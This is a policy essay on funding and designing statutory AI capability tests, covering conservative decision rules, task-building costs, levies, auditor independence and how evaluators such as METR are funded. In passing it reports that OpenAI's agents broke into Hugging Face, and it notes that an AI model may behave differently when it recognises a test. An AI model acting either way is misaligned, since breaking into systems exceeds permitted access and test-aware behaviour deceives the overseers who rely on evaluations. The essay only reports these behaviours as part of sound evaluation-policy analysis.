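Economists have a general argument for committing to a rule that is stricter than the evidence alone would justify. *A Theory of Conservatism* (Li, 2001) models a group whose members gather evidence for a shared decision, but each is tempted to leave the work to the others. The group can counter this by committing to reject the option it initially favours unless the evidence for it is strong. It will sometimes reject an option that the evidence moderately supports, but its members gather more evidence and make better decisions overall. *Decision-making in Committees*, a review by Li and Suen (2009), describes excessive caution as a partial remedy for such problems.

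Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, reaches the related conclusion that prohibiting a compromise can make investigating more valuable. In his example, an expert and the person he advises receive the same payoff from a decision. There are three possible situations, each with its own best action, and the middle action is a safe compromise. An expert who chooses the compromise without investigating has an expected payoff of −3, compared with 0 if he finds out the truth, so investigating is worth 3 to him. If the compromise is prohibited, his expected payoff is −7 without investigating and −1 with it, so investigating is worth 6.

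This argument counts against graduated duties, because they are largely compromises. But Szalay's expert and Li's group members want the right decision, while an AI developer usually wants clearance whether or not its system deserves it. The argument therefore applies more directly to an independent testing body that might be tempted to submit a vague report.

A stricter rule can still make a developer who is unsure of its own system gather more information. A developer that thinks its system is equally likely to have a horizon of 4 or 16 hours tests on about 750 tasks under the upper-bound rule, but only the minimum number under the point-estimate rule. If that minimum is 20 tasks, the point-estimate rule gives the wrong verdict 27% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the upper-bound rule, even though the upper-bound rule is biased against clearance.

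After the test, the regulator has a reason to abandon the strict rule. With 750 tasks, a system needs an estimate below about 5.9 hours to be cleared. Suppose the estimate is 7 hours. That result is about 260 times as likely from a 4-hour system as from a 16-hour one, so a regulator that shared the developer's initial belief would be almost certain that the system was under the limit. The rule would still require the regulator to classify the system, although clearing it would seem sensible and the developer would press for that.

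But if developers expect the regulator to give way, they will choose their tests as if the point-estimate rule applied. The unsure developer would run 20 tasks instead of 750, and the regulator would never receive the evidence that made leniency seem safe. Szalay acknowledges that his results would change substantially if the decision rule could be reconsidered after the expert gathered information. He limits them to cases where this is impractical or where concern for reputation prevents it. Judges are one example, because the law cannot change for every trial.

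The confidence level would be more credible in a statute than in a regulator's policy, because a statute is harder to relax in an individual case. The legislature could still let the regulator revise the level as evidence accumulated, as the FDA did when it withdrew its limit for diabetes drugs, but any revision would apply only to tests that had not yet begun. A developer with an estimate of 7 hours could then seek clearance by buying more tasks under a procedure that allows repeated testing, but not by asking for an exception.

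## Who should pay for precision

Measuring a time horizon involves two kinds of cost. Running a system on existing tasks mostly benefits that system's developer. Writing new long tasks and timing people on them can narrow the confidence interval of every system that later takes the test. In the earlier examples, the developer paid one price per task, usually $5,000, but a law would have to specify who pays for each kind of cost.

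### The price of a run and the price of a task

A run mainly costs computing power, which can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. That investigation was not a horizon test, but a horizon test with many long runs could also use a great many tokens.

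A new long task takes many hours of skilled work. If three people each spend 16 hours on one at $100 an hour, the timing alone costs $4,800, and failed attempts add to that. Some tasks also need expensive materials. An evaluator told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a realistic hacking test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

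Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new long task costs $50,000 to create and running one system on it costs $1,000. If the task is used in 12 or 13 official tests before it leaks or becomes obsolete, the full cost per test is about $5,000, the price in the earlier examples. But the first developer to need the task would have to pay $51,000.

### What five long tasks can show

In METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. This example treats all five as taking exactly 16 hours and sets a hypothetical limit at that length. A system is under the limit if it would succeed at fewer than half of all 16-hour tasks. It is cleared under the upper-bound rule only if the 95% upper bound on its success rate is below 50%.

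If the system's true success rate at 16 hours is 25%, its time horizon would be about 4.5 hours with the slope used to introduce the fitted curve, far below the limit.

| Independent 16-hour tasks | Most successes allowed | Chance that this system is cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 24% |
| 20 | 5 | 62% |
| 50 | 18 | 97% |

With five tasks, the system has to fail every one to be cleared. Repeat runs would hardly help its developer. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, even unlimited repeats of five tasks give only as much information as ten independent runs, and the chance of clearance stays at 24%. It doesn't rise between five and ten runs because successes come in whole numbers. A fitted curve would also use the results on shorter tasks, but the estimate would then depend on the curve having the right shape at lengths with few data.

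The problem is worse for a more capable system that completes all five tasks. The data then set no upper bound below 100% on its success rate, and running the same tasks again only produces more successes. However much its developer spent on runs, it could not show that the system was below a 50-hour limit, for example.

METR had expected the shortage. Its January 2026 note says that the team had done the least work that would give a solid result, because building tasks and timing people were both "super expensive", and that it now lacked tasks longer than two hours. A statute that demanded high reliability would require far more tasks. The note estimates that measuring the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

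METR's November 2026 update eased the shortage of long tasks, but most of its human times are reportedly estimates, so most of the cost of timing people on those tasks has yet to be paid.

### Why developers would build too few tasks

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain the shortage with a standard model of public goods. Let B be a benchmark's validity (how well it distinguishes between capable systems), V(B) its value to society and I the amount that someone invests in it, at a cost of C(I). Society would want investment to continue until

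V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side is the social value of a little more investment, and the right side is its cost. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it stops when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Because α is below 1, the producer stops too early.

The time-horizon example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose five developers each have a 4-hour system, the upper-bound rule applies with an 8-hour limit, and clearance is worth $100 million to each developer. No tasks exist yet. Building a task costs $50,000 and running it costs $1,000, both invented figures. Task noise is the same as before.

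| Arrangement | Tasks built | Cost to each developer | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer builds its own set | 470 each | $24 million | 91% |
| One developer builds a set and the others use it free | 470 | $24 million for the builder, $0.5 million for the others | 91% |
| All five share the cost | 730 | $8 million | 98% |

Sharing the cost of building tasks gives every developer a better chance of clearance for a third of the price. But each would rather wait for another developer to build them, and once 470 tasks exist, no developer gains enough from one more to pay for it alone.

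A developer has even less incentive to contribute tasks if the regulator refuses to test that developer's system on them, because the tasks would then help only its competitors. The regulator would have good reason to refuse, because the developer could train its system on tasks it wrote.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that tasks become more expensive as AI improves, because few experts can write problems that the best systems still fail. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial specialists earned an average of 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. These figures support the claim that hard evaluation work is expensive, but they come from one platform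 and mix evaluation with training work. They do not measure α or the cost of a complete benchmark.

Two features of a legal limit make the problem less severe than in their model. In the model, nobody can be excluded from using a benchmark once it becomes a public standard, but an official testing body could keep its tasks secret and charge for each test, which would recover some of the cost. A fixed limit also needs only tasks near one length. Once the best systems all succeed at tasks of around 8 hours, those tasks no longer distinguish between them, but they can still show whether a weaker system is under an 8-hour limit. These tasks would stop being useful because of leaks sooner than because of AI progress, unless the legislature raised the limit or used graduated duties that extended to much longer tasks.

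### Four ways to divide the bill

If the developer pays for testing, it has reason to stop when more testing is not worth the money, because it knows roughly what clearance is worth to it. The cost can also deter developers whose systems are over the limit from testing in the hope of being cleared by chance. But a developer that pays for everything has too little reason to build shared test tasks. If it also chooses the tester, it has power over the people who judge its system.

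**All developers pay a levy.** In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. At $50,000 per task, the lower figure would pay for 200 long tasks. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to pay the assessors it chooses.

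A levy is a good way to pay for building tasks because every developer that takes the test can benefit. But capital spending is a poor measure of that benefit, because a company that rents its computing power may have a very capable system and little capital spending. Contributors could also try to influence which tasks the fund pays for. Esposito and Zhang show that this temptation grows as more depends on the scores, and they recommend keeping the tasks secret while publishing the procedures for choosing them.

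**The regulator or taxpayer pays.** The public benefits from accurate classification, and a publicly funded tester can measure systems that their developers would rather not measure. Governments already provide some shared tests. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on data their developers have not seen.

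Free tests would remove the financial deterrent, though. Under the point-estimate rule, a minimum of about 260 tasks at $5,000 each deterred the developer of the 16-hour system from testing. If the state paid, that developer could try for a $100 million prize at no cost, with about a 1% chance of winning it. Other developers would also ask for tests that weren't worth their cost. A levy that developers owed whether or not they took a test would have the same weakness.

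The regulator could preserve the deterrent by charging $5,000 for each task in an official test, spending $1,000 to run the task and $4,000 to create new ones. The fees from a 260-task test would then pay for about 20 new tasks. Taxes or a levy would still have to pay for the first set of tasks.

**The developer pays for testing up to a set precision, and whoever disputes the result pays for any more.** Suppose the developer has to pay for 200 tasks and its system is estimated at 5 hours. The upper bound is about 8 hours 55 minutes, which is above the 8-hour threshold, so the regulator classifies the system. If the estimate stayed at 5 hours, about 106 more tasks would bring the upper bound below 8 hours, and the developer would pay roughly $530,000 for them. If the regulator had cleared the system but doubted the result, the regulator would pay for the extra tasks.

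This arrangement directs money to disputed cases, but it also gives the losing side another chance. The confidence bound would have to account for that, which would make the second test larger. Refunding successful challenges would help a developer that was confident in its system. Competitors could also be allowed to pay for challenges, but they might use them to delay a rival, so they should bear the cost if the verdict stood.

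A levy or public money should pay for building and timing the common tasks, and each developer should pay for the tests of its own system.

### The burden on small developers

A large developer and a small one could have identical systems and receive different verdicts. Suppose both systems have a 4-hour horizon, each task costs $5,000, and clearance is worth $100 million to the large developer and $5 million to the small one. Under the upper-bound rule, the large developer buys about 860 tasks and has a 99% chance of clearance, while the small one buys about 340 and has an 82% chance. The small developer spends 34% of the value of clearance on testing, compared with about 4% for the large one, and its system is still much more likely to be falsely classified.

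A required minimum adds to the difference. A 200-task minimum costs $1 million, and a developer with a 4-hour system would accept classification if clearance were worth less than about $1.6 million. Larger companies might welcome this cost because it keeps competitors out. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warns of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

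A discount would help, but it could also attract developers whose systems are over the limit. Under the point-estimate rule with 200 tasks, a 16-hour system has a 2.5% chance of clearance. If clearance is worth $5 million, that chance is worth $125,000. The test would not be worth trying at the full price of $1 million or at an 85% discount ($150,000), but it would be at a 90% discount ($100,000). The regulator can therefore offer generous discounts if it bases them on what clearance is worth to each developer, though it would need a measure of that value, such as revenue, that a developer could not easily understate.

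Small developers that adapt another company's model could also save money by testing their version against the original on the same tasks, provided that someone had already measured the original well. This comparison is more precise than estimating each model separately. If the original was far below the limit and the new version was only slightly more capable, a small test might be enough.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

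The best evidence on payment and independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent separate technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

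Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, even though the legal limits had not changed.

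The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. Paying auditors centrally without checking their work might have achieved less. Repeating measurements would be relatively cheap for an AI test, because a second tester could rerun a fifth of the tasks without building new ones. The regulator could also look for upper bounds that cluster just below 8 hours, although some clustering would occur even with honest testers if developers may stop testing as soon as they pass.

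AI tests also differ from smokestack readings in ways that could weaken the result. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a plant cannot easily detect which measurement is official. Randomly assigning testers would not prevent that, and it would be harder to arrange in a field with few qualified testers, some of which specialise in biology or cybersecurity.

### Drug fees and shared chemical tests

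In the United States, drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992 to review their applications. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, and the FDA can waive it for a small company's first application. Companies pay the regulator, not a reviewer they choose, and the fee does not depend on approval. They still pay for their own trials, so the fees fund reviewing evidence more than producing it.

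Fees can also influence a regulator less directly. The US programme came with deadlines for reviews, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the pressure came from the deadlines attached to the fees, so an AI regulator that charged fees should be able to extend a test when the confidence interval is still too wide.

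European chemical law offers a model for sharing the cost of tests that several companies need. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, companies that register the same substance must share data from tests on vertebrate animals, a rule meant to prevent duplicate testing. They must divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and each pays only for the information it needs for its own registration.

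A similar rule could repay developers that built long tasks. If one developer spent $5 million on 100 tasks, a second would pay it $2.5 million to use them. A third would pay $1.67 million, split equally between the first two, so that all three had paid the same amount. The first developer would still risk that nobody else paid to use the tasks. Unlike a toxicity study, which remains just as informative when another company uses it, an AI task has another chance to leak each time it is used. Later users should therefore pay less, or part of their payments should fund replacement tasks.

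### How AI evaluators are funded now

METR relies on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept large amounts of free tokens from those companies. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) described an earlier grant of about $17 million.

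At the invented price of $50,000 each, a tenth of the $71 million would pay for about 140 long tasks. But METR also plans to spend the money on incident investigations, risk assessments and studies of monitoring systems, and it may not find enough people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Donations also depend on donors' interests, but a legal test would need funding for as long as the law was in force.

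An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on AI companies for access to their systems. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of GPT-6 Astra but received four working days. A voluntary standard among evaluators states that independent evaluations often need at least 20. In four days, an evaluator would struggle to write new tasks, let alone time people on them.

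Some of these terms have improved. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given the six researchers access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff and has waived its right to block METR's reports, though it can still remove narrow categories of information. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI has also signed agreements that will give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

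A company can also have other business with its evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Koivula and Tlaie warn about this kind of conflict, citing Enron, which paid its auditor millions in consulting fees before collapsing. A central fund that chose the evaluator could exclude firms with such ties, but excluding everyone with personal or professional links to AI companies would leave very few experts.

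CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the White House accord, in which leading AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators, left open who would fund the evaluators. Several proposals would fund them by means other than individual contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in and assign the auditors neutrally. Developers would have good reason to opt in under the upper-bound rule, but not under the lower-bound rule.

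Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms and charges them fees. An AI version could likewise fund shared tasks through a levy, but the companies that paid it would need to have no say in which tasks the body used.

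### What the 2026 state laws require

State laws address auditors' qualifications more than their funding. California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Stan reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028.

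The model behind SB 813, described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, is a market in which licensed verifiers compete for AI companies' business and the companies choose whether to take part. Competition could lower the cost of running tests. But unless the state checked the verifiers' work, competition could also reward the verifier most likely to clear a system, as in Gujarat. A verifier that built a set of long tasks would have to recover the cost from its clients, so a competitor with cheaper, shorter tasks could charge less.

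Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. These audits check compliance, so they could establish whether a developer had followed its safety procedures and still add no tasks to the common supply. Tam adds that several bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before release, but none has become law.

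New York has chosen public funding. In November 2026 the state launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the programme can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. It could build and time long tasks without developers' money, but it would need access to unreleased systems to use those tasks in clearance decisions.
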